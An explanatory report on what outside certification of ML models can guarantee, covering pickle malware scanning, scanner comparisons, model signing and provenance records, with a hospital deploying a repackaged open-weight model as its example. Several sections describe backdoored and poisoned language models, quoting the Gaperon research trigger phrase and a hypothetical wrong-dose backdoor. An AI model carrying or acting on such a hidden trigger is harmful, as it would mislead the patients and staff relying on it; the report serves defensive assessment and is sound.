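# Security certification of machine-learning models before deployment: what outside analysis can and cannot guarantee

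## What is being certified, and against what

A security certification of a trained machine-learning model is a written statement by an outside party that an organisation relies on when deciding whether to put the model into use. To produce it, the examiner may scan the model's files for malicious code, check a digital signature, ask the model questions and grade the answers, search its internals for signs of manipulation, or audit the company that made it. The resulting documents can look similar but support quite different conclusions.

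In this report, the supplier is whoever trains, alters or distributes the model. The buyer is the organisation that will deploy it, even if the model is free. The assessor is the outside firm or body that examines the model and reports on it.

### What the buyer downloads

In a February 2026 account of its research on manipulated language models, Microsoft describes a language model as a combination of weights and code. The weights are large tables of numbers, and the code turns those numbers into output. Training software, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples until the model predicts text well. Nobody can read off what any one of the billions of numbers contributes. Suppliers distribute the weights in files, together with a tokenizer (which cuts text into the word fragments, or tokens, that the model works on), configuration data and sometimes scripts. An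 open-weight model is one whose supplier publishes these files for anyone to download and run.

A hospital that wants a language model to draft discharge letters and summarise patient records, without those records leaving the building, can run an open-weight model on its own machines. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined what Chinese hospitals announced in the two months after DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. All ten of the regional and smaller hospitals in the sample ran the model locally, partly because of policy requirements and partly because it is difficult to strip identifying details from patient data. Eight of the ten settled for a version with 32 or 70 billion weights, a choice shaped by cost. The paper estimates that hardware for the full model, with 671 billion weights, costs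 two million yuan a year or more, against 100,000 to 300,000 yuan for the 32-billion version.

The example hospital might do the same and find a compact version on a public hub. The account offering it may well have no connection with the laboratory that trained the original. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest hub for open models, counts more than two million public models and reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025.

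Many of these people quantise models, storing the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and then redistribute the result. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report in which Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised models, ranks as the third-largest source of derivative models. The hospital may therefore have two suppliers, the laboratory and the repackager, and know the name of only one.

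The hospital cannot easily avoid this dependence. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out that the high cost of training pushes organisations to share and reuse models, which helps attackers because one compromised model can reach many users. By Hugging Face's count, the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of downloads. When a supplier releases weights without the training data and code, the developer's decisions become everyone else's defaults, as Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* observes. The hospital then has the weights but cannot retrace how they were produced.

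### Two kinds of tampering

Microsoft separates tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. In the first case, an attacker hides malicious code in the model's files or metadata, and loading the model is enough to run it on the host computer. The damage to the hospital could begin before the model has read a single record. This is ordinary malware, and Microsoft treats standard software security and malware scanning as the first line of defence.

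Tampering with the weights is called model poisoning. The attacker arranges the training so that the model learns a harmful behaviour, without adding any foreign program. The computer performs the same multiplications and additions as it would for a clean model, with somewhat different numbers. A malware scanner has nothing to catch, because a poisoned model produces text just as any other language model does.

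Bullwinkel and colleagues describe several ways a model can be poisoned. An attacker who controls the whole training process can upload a poisoned model to an open repository. An attacker without that control can plant documents on the web for others to collect as training data. A well-meaning developer may also include poisoned data by accident. In the last two cases the supplier doesn't know the model is poisoned, so its sincere assurance that it did nothing wrong is weak evidence that the model is clean. A huge training set does not necessarily dilute the poison. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough even for large models.

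### A backdoor that does no harm

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, and the trigger can be a pattern, a word or a circumstance. Bullwinkel and colleagues write this as a conditional rule. If *x* is the input, *y* the output and *T* the trigger, then the model's probability of producing *y* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*ₜ(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*, and *p*ᵦ(*y* | *x*) otherwise,

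where *p*ᵦ is the baseline behaviour and *p*ₜ the behaviour the attacker wants. On this definition, a test whose inputs all lack *T* measures only *p*ᵦ, however many inputs it uses.

Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, has a backdoor that its developers openly inserted for research. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) prints the French trigger in full: "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". Adding this phrase to an English text makes the model continue in French. Three other Latin words make it continue in German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reproduces some of the training texts that taught the model to switch. In one, an English sentence about software for storing and analysing "large volumes" breaks off, the French trigger follows, and the sentence resumes with "de données".

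According to *Gaperon* (2025), the developers scattered 25,600 such texts for each language through the training data, and the model was trained on each text once. They then tested the triggers on 1,000 new documents. The smallest model switched language about 90% of the time and the largest about 99%. These percentages are attack success rates, the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoor produces the intended behaviour.

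Poisoned training data do not always produce a backdoor. Antoun and colleagues also ran early tests on Apertus, a model family whose training data included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, and could not reliably trigger the intended behavior. They suspect there were too few examples. So a buyer who knows the training data were poisoned still cannot tell from that alone whether the finished model has a backdoor.

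Language switching is harmless, but the same mechanism could produce a harmful response. If the trigger were the name of a drug and the learned response were a wrong dose, the hospital's model could draft faultless letters throughout any trial that did not mention the drug.

### Two meanings of "integrity"

Suppliers and assessors often promise "integrity", which can mean either that the files have not changed since the supplier released them or that nothing was wrong with the model at release.

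Gaperon shows how different these are. A buyer can download the developers' own files, confirm that every byte matches the release, and still receive the Latin triggers, because the developers planted them during training. A digital signature can support the claim that the files are unchanged, but it doesn't show what the model had already learned. Conversely, a quantised copy will fail a byte-for-byte comparison with the original but may be benign. The example hospital downloaded a repackaged copy, so it needs to know what the laboratory released, what the repackager did to it, and whether the files have changed since then.

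The industry uses "integrity" for both claims without distinguishing them. HiddenLayer, which sells a model scanner, lists "Model Integrity" as a capability and describes it as analysis of the model's layers and tensors (the blocks of numbers that hold the weights) to detect tampering or corruption. Microsoft describes integrity protections from development to deployment, which covers both meanings, and adds that benign failures as well as attacks can produce backdoor-like behaviour. A buyer who sees "integrity" on a certificate should find out which claim the assessor is making.

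### Certificates of analysis and certificates of conformity

Buyers of chemicals and medicines face a related problem, since they cannot judge a white powder by looking at it. They rely on a certificate of analysis, which reports the results of named tests on one identified batch. The World Health Organization (WHO) first published a template in 2002. The later version, *Model certificate of analysis* (2018), has the laboratory identify the batch and its original manufacturer, then list each test with its method, the acceptable limits and the result, as a number where possible. The laboratory also states whether the sample fell within the limits, and a responsible person signs and dates the certificate. The certificate includes an expiry or retest date, and may specify storage and shipping conditions that must be met for it to remain valid.

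When a trader repackages a medicine and issues a new certificate, WHO wants the certificate to name the original manufacturer and the laboratory that did the tests, with the manufacturer's own certificate attached. The hospital's download is a close parallel but a harder case, because quantising a model changes the model itself, whereas repackaging a medicine changes only the box.

Even in the well-regulated medicines trade, a supplier's certificate is not enough on its own. Kenya's veterinary medicines regulator, VMD (2023), expects identification tests as a minimum, along with periodic validation of the supplier's results and, if feasible, audits of the supplier's site. In separate guidance on testing medicines, WHO accepts a manufacturer's batch certificate where, for example, the site meets good manufacturing practice, an authority supervises it regularly, and there is no specific reason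 for doubt. Much of the trust in the certificate depends on that supervision, and an account on a model hub may have no comparable supervision.

A certificate of conformity states that a product or organisation meets the requirements of a named standard or law. ISO/IEC's international vocabulary for the field, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". It defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated", which may be detailed or general. For medicines, for example, the signatory under the Government of Canada's *International Harmonized Requirements for Batch Certification* certifies that the named sites made and packaged the batch in full compliance with good manufacturing practice. Testing a tablet could not establish this compliance, because it concerns how people worked.

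A certificate of conformity and WHO's certificate of analysis both give a verdict on compliance, but the certificate of analysis also gives the results on which the verdict rests. A certificate of conformity may give only the verdict, and is then only as informative as the requirements behind it. For example, an assessor could truthfully certify that a supplier's management procedures conform to a standard while the supplier's model weights contain a backdoor, if the standard does not require anyone to look for one. The assurance a certificate gives also does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees, according to a note to the ISO/IEC definition of attestation reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*.

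### Four questions to put to any certificate

The comparison yields four practical questions: which object did the assessor examine, for which property, by which method, and for how long does the result hold? These questions apply to statements already in circulation. Microsoft, for instance, uses HiddenLayer's scanner on models in its Azure catalogue, and the resulting attestations appear on the models' information pages.

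A certification has to apply to a particular set of files. The name "DeepSeek-R1" is not specific enough, because hospitals in the survey by Lv and colleagues used it for versions with 32 to 671 billion weights, and results for the largest cannot be assumed to hold for a smaller one. The example hospital must also confirm that the files examined are the ones it will run. An attestation for a copy in the Azure catalogue does not cover a repackaged version from another site. The assessor may also have examined only some of the files, such as the weights without the tokenizer or without the scripts that load them.

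A certificate needs to name a specific property, because "secure" is too vague to test. The claim that a model contains no backdoor is far harder to support than the claim that its files contain no code that runs on loading, though both are definite. Microsoft calls testing for known behaviours "relatively straightforward" and regards assurance against unknown manipulation as the more critical challenge. The comparison with medicines is weaker here, because a laboratory can test a batch against a specification drawn up in advance, whereas an attacker chooses a backdoor's trigger and has every reason to choose one that the assessor will not think of.

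How much a clean result shows depends on the test method. ISO/IEC defines testing as determining characteristics "according to a procedure", and the hospital needs to know that procedure, how often it misses planted faults, and how often it raises a false alarm. It also needs to know what access the assessor had. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, for example, requires the model files, so it cannot work on a model reachable only through an online service.

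The duration of a certification matters because both the deployed system and the list of known vulnerabilities change. The hospital may train the model further on its own letters, update the surrounding software, or move to a newer version. Hugging Face puts the average period of active engagement with an open model at about six weeks. Even an unchanged file can be due for a retest, because a scan for known vulnerabilities covers only those known on the day of the scan.

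## Scanning the model's files for malicious code

A static scan checks a model's files, without running the model, for malicious code that would execute when the model is loaded. It needs only the files and usually takes seconds, so it is a natural first test for an assessor to offer.

### Why opening a model can run code

Pickle is Python's standard tool for saving objects to disk. *Pickle Scanning*, a page of Hugging Face's hub documentation, describes a pickle file as a stack of instructions, which Python runs one by one to rebuild the saved object, such as a set of weight tables. Most of the instructions do simple things, like reading a piece of text or storing an item for later. Others import a function from a Python library on the computer, or call an imported function with arguments taken from the file. Harmless models use these too, because many of the objects a library saves can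 be rebuilt only with that library's own functions.

A pickle file can't define its own functions, only refer to ones that already exist on the computer. This restriction gives little protection, because the existing functions include built-in Python functions that run any text as program code. Hugging Face demonstrates the problem with a file that holds one harmless sentence. Loading the file prints a taunt on the screen and then returns the sentence as expected. The hospital's model file could use the same method to copy patient records, and the model could still load and work normally.

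PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, saves weights as pickle by default. Most model formats still relied on pickle in September 2025, according to *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), in which the security firm Trail of Bits describes its own scanner. PyTorch does have a restricted loading mode, which accepts only tensors and simple data types and blocks imports during loading (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, 2025).

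### Formats that hold only numbers

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed for weights, contains no instructions. The file begins with an index of the tensors' names, number types, shapes and positions, and the rest is the numbers. To read it, a program copies the numbers into memory. Although Trail of Bits has its own tool, it thinks the best defence against pickle attacks is to avoid pickle and choose a format such as safetensors.

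A weights-only file contains only numbers, so a program still has to define which calculations to perform with them. Digregorio and colleagues point out that weights-only formats shift the problem of trust to this code. The hospital probably already has the code for a common architecture, in a library it uses for other models. If the architecture is unusual, however, the supplier may include scripts in the download, and a malicious script is as dangerous as a malicious pickle file.

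A model file can be unsafe even if its format contains only data and no program code. Keras and Skops, two Python tools, can save a complete model by describing its structure in JSON, a plain-text data format. The loading software then turns the description back into Python objects. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in the two tools, each of which let a crafted model run arbitrary code when loaded. The developers have since fixed them, but many users download old versions. When the researchers reported one of the flaws, Google's security team replied that it did not consider Keras's "safe mode" reliable enough to be a security boundary.

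The name "safe mode" evidently reassured Keras users. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 practitioners to rate, from one to ten, how comfortable they would be loading a shared Keras model. The average was 4.5 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on.

Safetensors does less than Keras or Skops and avoids this problem, but it does not remove a backdoor in the weights. Converting the Gaperon models from pickle to safetensors would copy the same numbers into a different file format, and the Latin phrases would still make the models switch language.

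### From file to verdict

A scanner first identifies the file's format, since each format needs its own analysis. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the documentation for a commercial scanner, lists nine types, including pickle and GGUF, a single-file format common among quantised models. The scanner recognises each type from the file's first bytes and its extension.

The scanner then unpacks the file without executing it. Many model files are compressed archives containing a pickle or a JSON description. Some malicious files are small when compressed but expand enough during unpacking to crash the system, and HiddenLayer checks for this risk. For a pickle, the scanner reads the instructions as text. Hugging Face does this with a standard Python utility, then extracts the list of imports and displays it beside the file with suspicious entries highlighted.

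Many scanners compare a file's imports with a list of functions known to be dangerous and raise an alarm if they find a match. Trail of Bits argues that such a list can never be complete, because it would have to cover virtually every Python library. Its scanner, Fickling, can instead allow a short list of harmless imports and block all others. The firm drew up this list from 3,000 pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories. In the firm's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones.

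*DITTO* (2026), a paper that proposes a competing scanner, reports almost the opposite: Fickling marked 99.6% of the benign models it scanned as malicious. *DITTO* attributes this to Fickling's default list, which permits only a few built-in Python types and rejects the library functions that ordinary models need. The two results probably concern different lists in the same tool. If an assessor's report names the scanner but omits its settings, readers therefore can't tell whether the test was useful or was one that almost every model fails.

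A list of imports also gives little information about what a function is used for. A function that reads files may load the model's vocabulary or someone's passwords. JFrog's software therefore has a second stage that analyses any code that runs when the model is loaded, to decide whether it is malicious. *SafePickle* (2026) instead trains a classifier on features of pickle files, so that nobody has to write a separate policy for each library.

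Some scanners also check for known vulnerabilities, which are published flaws in the software that will load the model. A file with no recognisable malware may still have a structure that exploits such a flaw. The result depends on the hospital's version of the loading software as well as the date of the scan.

The scan ends with a report, and "no threat found" is only one possible result. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a completed scan with no security finding from an unsupported file format, an unfinished analysis and an error. A certificate that shows only a green tick can hide these differences.

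### HiddenLayer's verification in the Azure catalogue

The verification on a catalogue model's information page, or model card, comes from a scan that HiddenLayer runs on third-party and open models before they enter the collection that Azure AI curates. Dang, a HiddenLayer vice president, co-wrote the announcement that Microsoft published in May 2024, which names four checks:

- Malware analysis looks for malicious code embedded in the model.
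- Vulnerability assessment looks for published flaws and for "zero-day" flaws, those without a fix when attackers first exploit them.
- Backdoor detection looks for evidence of supply-chain attacks and backdoors, with arbitrary code execution and network calls as the examples.
- Model integrity analysis looks for tampering or corruption.

The third check, "backdoor detection," is easy to misread. It looks for signs that a file would run code or contact a network. The hospital's imagined wrong-dose backdoor does neither, so a model could pass the check with a learned backdoor like that intact. Searching the weights for a learned backdoor takes different methods.

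The integrity check is harder to assess from the outside. According to a HiddenLayer datasheet, customers can record a "known-good state" of a model as a baseline for spotting later tampering. Like model signing, such a baseline cannot reveal poisoning that happened before the customer recorded it. The datasheet mentions dynamic analysis (running something and observing it), but HiddenLayer's description of the Azure verification mentions only "static detection and analysis". A buyer cannot tell from these accounts whether anyone ran the catalogue's models as part of the check.

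HiddenLayer's summary of the result is much broader than any of this. On its website, the company tells buyers that each scanned model receives verification that it is "free from vulnerabilities, malicious code, and tampering". In its launch press release (HiddenLayer, 2024), it also promised verification that models were "free from" such threats. In its more detailed description, however, HiddenLayer says it provides verification when it has completed a scan *for* them. HiddenLayer can vouch that it completed a scan, but no scan can establish that a model is free from all vulnerabilities, least of all those that nobody has discovered.

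Microsoft, whose venture fund invests in HiddenLayer, is more careful. In a March 2025 post about the catalogue, it repeats the four checks but concedes that "no scans can detect all malicious action". It advises organisations to base their trust above all on their own view of the model's provider. That is sensible advice for a model from a well-known laboratory, but it gives the hospital little help if the provider is an anonymous repackager.

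The scans also cover fewer models than a visitor to the catalogue might assume. At the launch, Dang wrote that HiddenLayer did not scan customers' fine-tuned models, models they imported directly from Hugging Face, or proprietary models that Microsoft offered as a service. By March 2025 Microsoft said it ran the scans on its "highest-visibility models". For DeepSeek R1, experts also examined the source code and testers attacked the system, but the model card had no indicator for this additional work. The same month, a Microsoft employee asked on the company's public forum whether an unscanned model was unsafe to use. Ng (2025) noted in *When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog* that the model was a small open-source one from the catalogue's Hugging Face section.

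The scheme appears to have continued into 2026, since HiddenLayer still describes it in the present tense, with the "free from" wording unchanged. Neither company's account gives the number of models currently verified, so a buyer has to check each model's card. A model without a verification has no published scan result, but it has not necessarily failed a scan.

### Several scanners on one page

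Hugging Face instead shows results from several scanners side by side. According to its *Malware Scanning*, the company's own system scans every file in a repository for malware each time someone commits a change. If any file is unsafe, visitors see a warning. If a file has no badge, its scan may be waiting to start, still running or broken.

Hugging Face scans files for malware with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. In its older documentation, Hugging Face warns that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, but Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since added detection for common pickle-based formats. Hugging Face also runs its own check of pickle imports and says it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

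Outside companies also supply scan results. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation describes how Guardian, a product of the security company Protect AI, checks public repositories for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. A companion page on JFrog's scanner explains that code in a model file is not always malicious and that JFrog designed the scanner to reduce false alarms. VirusTotal (2025), a service that analyses suspicious files, announced in October 2025 that its results would also appear on the hub.

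Five scan results on a page may not all be independent. VirusTotal was adding support for picklescan, Hugging Face's tool for checking pickle imports, and Cisco describes ClamAV as one of VirusTotal's engines. Two results may therefore rest partly on the same analysis, with the same gaps.

When the scanners disagree, Hugging Face goes by the most severe result. Digregorio and colleagues found this by uploading eleven test files with Hugging Face's permission. Four were harmless and seven were malicious, including files that exploited the flaws the researchers had found in Keras and Skops. They ran the test several weeks after the flaws became public, so the scanner companies had time to respond.

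Hugging Face's final label was "Unsafe" for four of the seven malicious files. Only Protect AI flagged one of these, while JFrog found no issue, so the severity rule worked as intended. A fifth file never received a final label because JFrog's scan remained in the queue. The rule also led Hugging Face to label two harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a component for custom code, although the code did nothing.

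The remaining two malicious files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. JFrog's result was "not a model" and Protect AI's was "No issue", and Hugging Face's system combined these into the label "Safe". This outcome should worry a buyer most, because the label did not distinguish a file that had passed a scan from one that no scanner could examine. Hugging Face may have corrected these cases since, but the same confusion can arise with any new format.

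JFrog warns its customers that Hugging Face may mark a model dangerous when JFrog's product does not, and vice versa. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 practitioners, and 39 felt more comfortable loading a model from a hub with integrated scanners.

### Using a scan as a gate

An organisation that downloads many models would like a simple rule that admits a model to its internal library if its scan is clean and rejects it otherwise. *Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a study published by the cybersecurity training institute SANS, tested whether static analysis is dependable enough to serve as such a "certification gate". Nice built a collection of clean and poisoned model files, using three common ways of saving models and several families of high-risk pickle instructions, and ran four tools on them: Python's own instruction reader, Fickling, and two scanners designed for models, ModelScan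 and PickleScan.

Scanning files before loading them could detect the planted code, but some tools flagged too many benign models, and others missed poisoned files in particular formats. Nice concludes that a pass/fail rule based on a single tool is brittle.

Lan and colleagues at eBay quantified a similar comparison. They built 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped copies and variants together, which gave 70 malicious groups, 65 harmless groups and ten damaged groups that they deliberately did not label as either. The table shows the results for the malicious and harmless groups. "No decision" means the scanner could not finish or did not support the file.

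| Scanner | Malicious: flagged | Malicious: no decision | Harmless: flagged | Harmless: cleared | Harmless: no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 70 | 0 | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 22 | 48 | 0 | 45 | 20 |
| Fickling | 60 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 15 |

ModelScan made no mistakes in the 67 cases it decided, so a vendor could truthfully advertise 100% accuracy. But it reached no decision on 48 of the 70 malicious groups. If an organisation accepts files whose scans are unfinished, all 48 get in, and ModelScan is a poor gate. If the organisation rejects them, no malicious groups get in and ModelScan is the best of the three scanners, although 20 of the 65 harmless groups are also kept out.

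Adding more scanners did not solve the problem of false alarms. ModelAudit alone caught every malicious group, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Combining it with the other scanners, under a rule that blocks a file if any scanner flags it, left both figures unchanged. Lan and colleagues caution that many of these alarms were reasonable in a sense, because the harmless files contained constructs that could run code, even though they did nothing bad with them. A cautious hospital might want to reject every file that can run code, but requiring safetensors would be a simpler way to enforce that policy.

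These rates also depend on the test collection. Lan and colleagues made all their files artificially and chose the proportions themselves, so their 92% false-alarm rate does not predict the rate for ordinary downloads. On a different collection, *PickleBall* (2025) found that ModelScan passed nine malicious models as benign, five of them because its list lacked the functions they used. Another tool, ModelTracer, missed 40 of 84 malicious models. Researchers have also deliberately evaded such scanners, as Trail of Bits did with a malicious test file that went undetected on Hugging Face.

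### The hospital's clean scan

If a scan of the hospital's quantised DeepSeek model comes back clean, the hospital should still check that the report lists every file in the download, including any scripts, and gives the scanner's version and settings. The report should also show that the scanner supports each file's format and finished each analysis. The benchmark by Lan and colleagues excluded safetensors and GGUF, so its detection rates would not apply if the hospital's copy came in either format.

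Given those details, the scan is good evidence that the files contain none of the malicious code the scanner can recognise. The hospital can then reasonably load the model, first on a machine with no patient records and no network connection in case the scanner missed something. For a safetensors file with no accompanying scripts, the scan adds little, since the format excludes most of what the scanner looks for.

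The scan provides no comparable evidence about the drug-name backdoor. Lan and colleagues state that static scanners of this kind cannot show that the weights are free of backdoors.

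## Verifying that a model is unchanged

A clean scan applies only to the files the assessor scanned. The hospital may download its copy weeks later from another site, and nobody could spot an altered number among 32 billion by eye. With a cryptographic hash and a digital signature, the hospital can confirm that its files match the examined ones byte for byte and see who vouched for them.

### Hashes and signatures

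A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called the file's hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always has the same digest, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. There are more possible files than digests, so some files must share a digest, but nobody knows a feasible way to find two that do. An attacker who alters the weights therefore can't hide the change by adjusting the rest of the file until its digest matches the original.

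A digest helps only if the hospital gets it from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who controls a download page can replace both the file and the digest printed beside it. Digital signatures reduce this problem. The supplier uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the digest, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature against the digest. Nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes. The hospital then needs only the supplier's genuine public key, which works for every model the supplier signs with that private key.

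### Signing a whole model

A signature on the weights alone would leave an attacker free to change the tokenizer or the configuration. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, therefore published a specification in June 2025 that covers all of a model's files with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, which Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer helped to develop. It works as follows:

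1. The supplier's software computes a digest for every file.
2. It lists the file paths and digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves manifest and signature together in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files untouched.
4. The supplier publishes this signature file with the model.
5. The buyer's software checks the signature on the manifest, computes the digests of the downloaded files again, and compares them with the list. One mismatch is enough for the check to fail.

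*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that software can hash sections of a very large file in parallel. A buyer who uses only the safetensors version from a repository that also holds pickle files can check just the files it needs. CoSAI recommends checking right after the download and again just before loading, since someone could alter the files in between. The hospital should also make sure that every file it loads appears in the manifest. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the open-source signing tool skips files related to the version-control system git by default.

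A supplier that signs with the same private key for years has to protect it for that long. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, offers an alternative, described in its *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The developer or automated training job logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate tied to that account that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can detect it from the unexpected log entry, but only if someone there monitors the log.

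### NVIDIA's catalogue

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models carry a badge on their pages. To check a signed model, a user installs an open-source tool, downloads the model and its signature file, fetches NVIDIA's public certificate, and runs one command. If everything matches, the tool prints "Verification succeeded."

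The certificate comes from an NGC web address. A user who downloads the model, signature and certificate from the same place at the same time is trusting that no attacker has taken over that place. The check is stronger if the user has a copy of the certificate from an earlier date or compares it with one from another source.

NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it. CoSAI points out that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication, and suggests signing at both points. NVIDIA's example of a signed model page is for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. A valid NVIDIA signature on those files is evidence that NVIDIA published them. A buyer would need a signature or digests from Meta to establish that the files also match Meta's release.

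### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed a particular manifest, and that the files have not changed since. It identifies NVIDIA as the signer only if the key belongs to NVIDIA and nobody else has used it. The signature alone doesn't show who trained the model or on what data, whether anyone tested it, or whether it has a backdoor.

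CoSAI acknowledges in its guide that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but it also tells suppliers there that signing makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". The cryptography does not support the claim of immunity, because a supplier can also sign a carelessly made model.

An anonymous repackager can also sign a model, because the OpenSSF format accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance whose signatures it will accept. Google (2023) argued that signatures would expose attacks like PoisonGPT, a tampered language model, because the altered model would either fail verification or be traceable to the culprit. However, the signature may be traceable only to a throwaway account. Signing is much more useful against someone impersonating a well-known laboratory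 than against someone with no reputation to lose.

Google (2025) shows the points in a model's supply chain where an attacker could interfere, and judges that signing could prevent most of these attacks. That is plausible for tampering after the model is signed, but signing doesn't help if the attacker gets in first, as happened at SolarWinds, whose Orion software many organisations used to manage their networks. In October 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021), SolarWinds sent its customers an update that contained test code from intruders. By February 2020 the intruders had inserted a backdoor (ordinary malicious code, not a backdoor learned by a model) into Orion's source code. SolarWinds then signed the software and delivered it through its normal updates.

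*Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, confirms that the malicious file was signed with SolarWinds' legitimate certificate. The US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In December 2020, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected devices. Tenable's *Solorigate* quotes SolarWinds' estimate that "fewer than 18,000" customers had an active installation of the compromised software.

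Any customer who checked the signature would have correctly found that SolarWinds had signed the file and that nobody had changed it since. CoSAI cites the incident as an example of leaked signing keys, but CISA's account suggests the attackers didn't need to steal a key. Microsoft also concluded that they probably inserted the malicious code before SolarWinds signed its files. Sigstore's short-lived certificates protect against stolen keys, so they would not have prevented this attack.

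In *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, published on HiddenLayer's website, Pearcy (2025) writes that the SolarWinds backdoor went unnoticed for months partly because it had a valid signature, and concludes that buyers should scan models as well as verify signatures. HiddenLayer sells a scanner, so it stands to gain from this advice. The advice is still sound for malicious code, but a file scan would miss a backdoor that the model learned in training.

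### Records of how a model was made

A provenance record adds signed information about how the model was produced. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives some other fact, such as a benchmark score. Each claim identifies the party making it. An assessor could therefore issue a certificate of analysis as a signed property claim, which would tie the test results to an exact digest rather than an imprecise name like "DeepSeek-R1".

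Software developers already have a format for provenance claims, called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Sigstore has a separate project that generates SLSA records for models trained on GitHub's or Google's cloud services. These records can combine information from the cloud service and the model's supplier. The cloud service can confirm which program ran and which files it read, but not whether a data file matches the supplier's description, such as "filtered medical textbooks", because it handled the file without checking its contents.

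A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's parts. In 2026, CISA and its partners in the G7 group of large economies issued guidance on bills of materials for AI. Mondaq's *AI Bills Of Materials (AI-BOMs) And Model Provenance*, a legal article for manufacturers, summarises what they list:

- the models and their versions
- the datasets used in training and fine-tuning, and where those came from
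- the software and infrastructure that the system depends on
- outside services that it calls

The article urges buyers to demand these records in their contracts, along with updates and audit rights, but the hospital has no contract with the stranger whose model it downloaded. If that person supplied a bill of materials, the entries about training data would repeat the original laboratory's statements. A signature on the bill would show who had made or repeated each statement, but not whether it was true. CoSAI's remedy for a false claim is for buyers to stop trusting whoever made it, which helps only after someone has discovered that the claim is false.

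Many signed models don't yet come with information about their history, such as the sources of their training data. The OpenSSF format has room for extra metadata, but in 2025 its developers described support for these details as future work. A signature from that period typically covers only the list of files.

Even a complete and truthful record can describe poisoned data. Such a record for Gaperon would list every training file with its correct digest, including the files that contain the Latin triggers, but someone would still have to find the triggers. A developer who had included poisoned data by accident could sign an equally accurate record.

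Provenance records are more useful once a problem is known. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the records show which models were trained on it. Mondaq's article gives the example of a factory whose inspection system starts to miss defects after the vendor updates the model. Without a history of the model, its data and its software, the factory may be unable to tell an ordinary decline in performance from the effects of a corrupted dataset or a tampered file.

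If a model has no trustworthy records, its weights can provide some evidence of its origin. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a free tool that estimates whether two models share an origin. It first compares their architectures. If the result is unclear, it compares features of the weights, such as the geometric relationships between the numbers that represent each token. These relationships are specific to a training run and survive fine-tuning.

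The hospital could use such a tool to test the repackager's claim that its model derives from DeepSeek's, but it should ask for the comparison of weights. The tool classifies models with identical architecture specifications as related without further checks, although the same article notes that a configuration file can't show whether anyone copied the weights. Even a match would tell the hospital little about what the repackager had added, because a poisoned derivative of DeepSeek's model is still a derivative.

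### Changes after certification

Suppose the assessor examined and signed the laboratory's original model, and the hospital now adapts it. Any change to a signed file makes the original signature fail. CoSAI wants whoever fine-tunes, quantises or otherwise alters a model to sign the new version. How many of the earlier test results still apply depends on the change.

**Fine-tuning** means training the model further, for example on the hospital's own letters. It can change the model's behaviour even on text unrelated to the new training data. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3 on programming examples and then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. After a single pass through the programming data, a statistical test had a better than even chance of distinguishing its continuations from the original model's. The continuations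 were not necessarily worse, but an assessor's results for the original model would no longer describe the fine-tuned model's behaviour exactly.

**An adapter** is a small set of extra weights, produced by fine-tuning, that the software applies on top of the original model. The original files don't change, so their signature remains valid even though the combined model may behave very differently. A hospital that checks only the original files could miss the adapter. The adapter needs its own signature, and the assessor needs to test it together with the original model.

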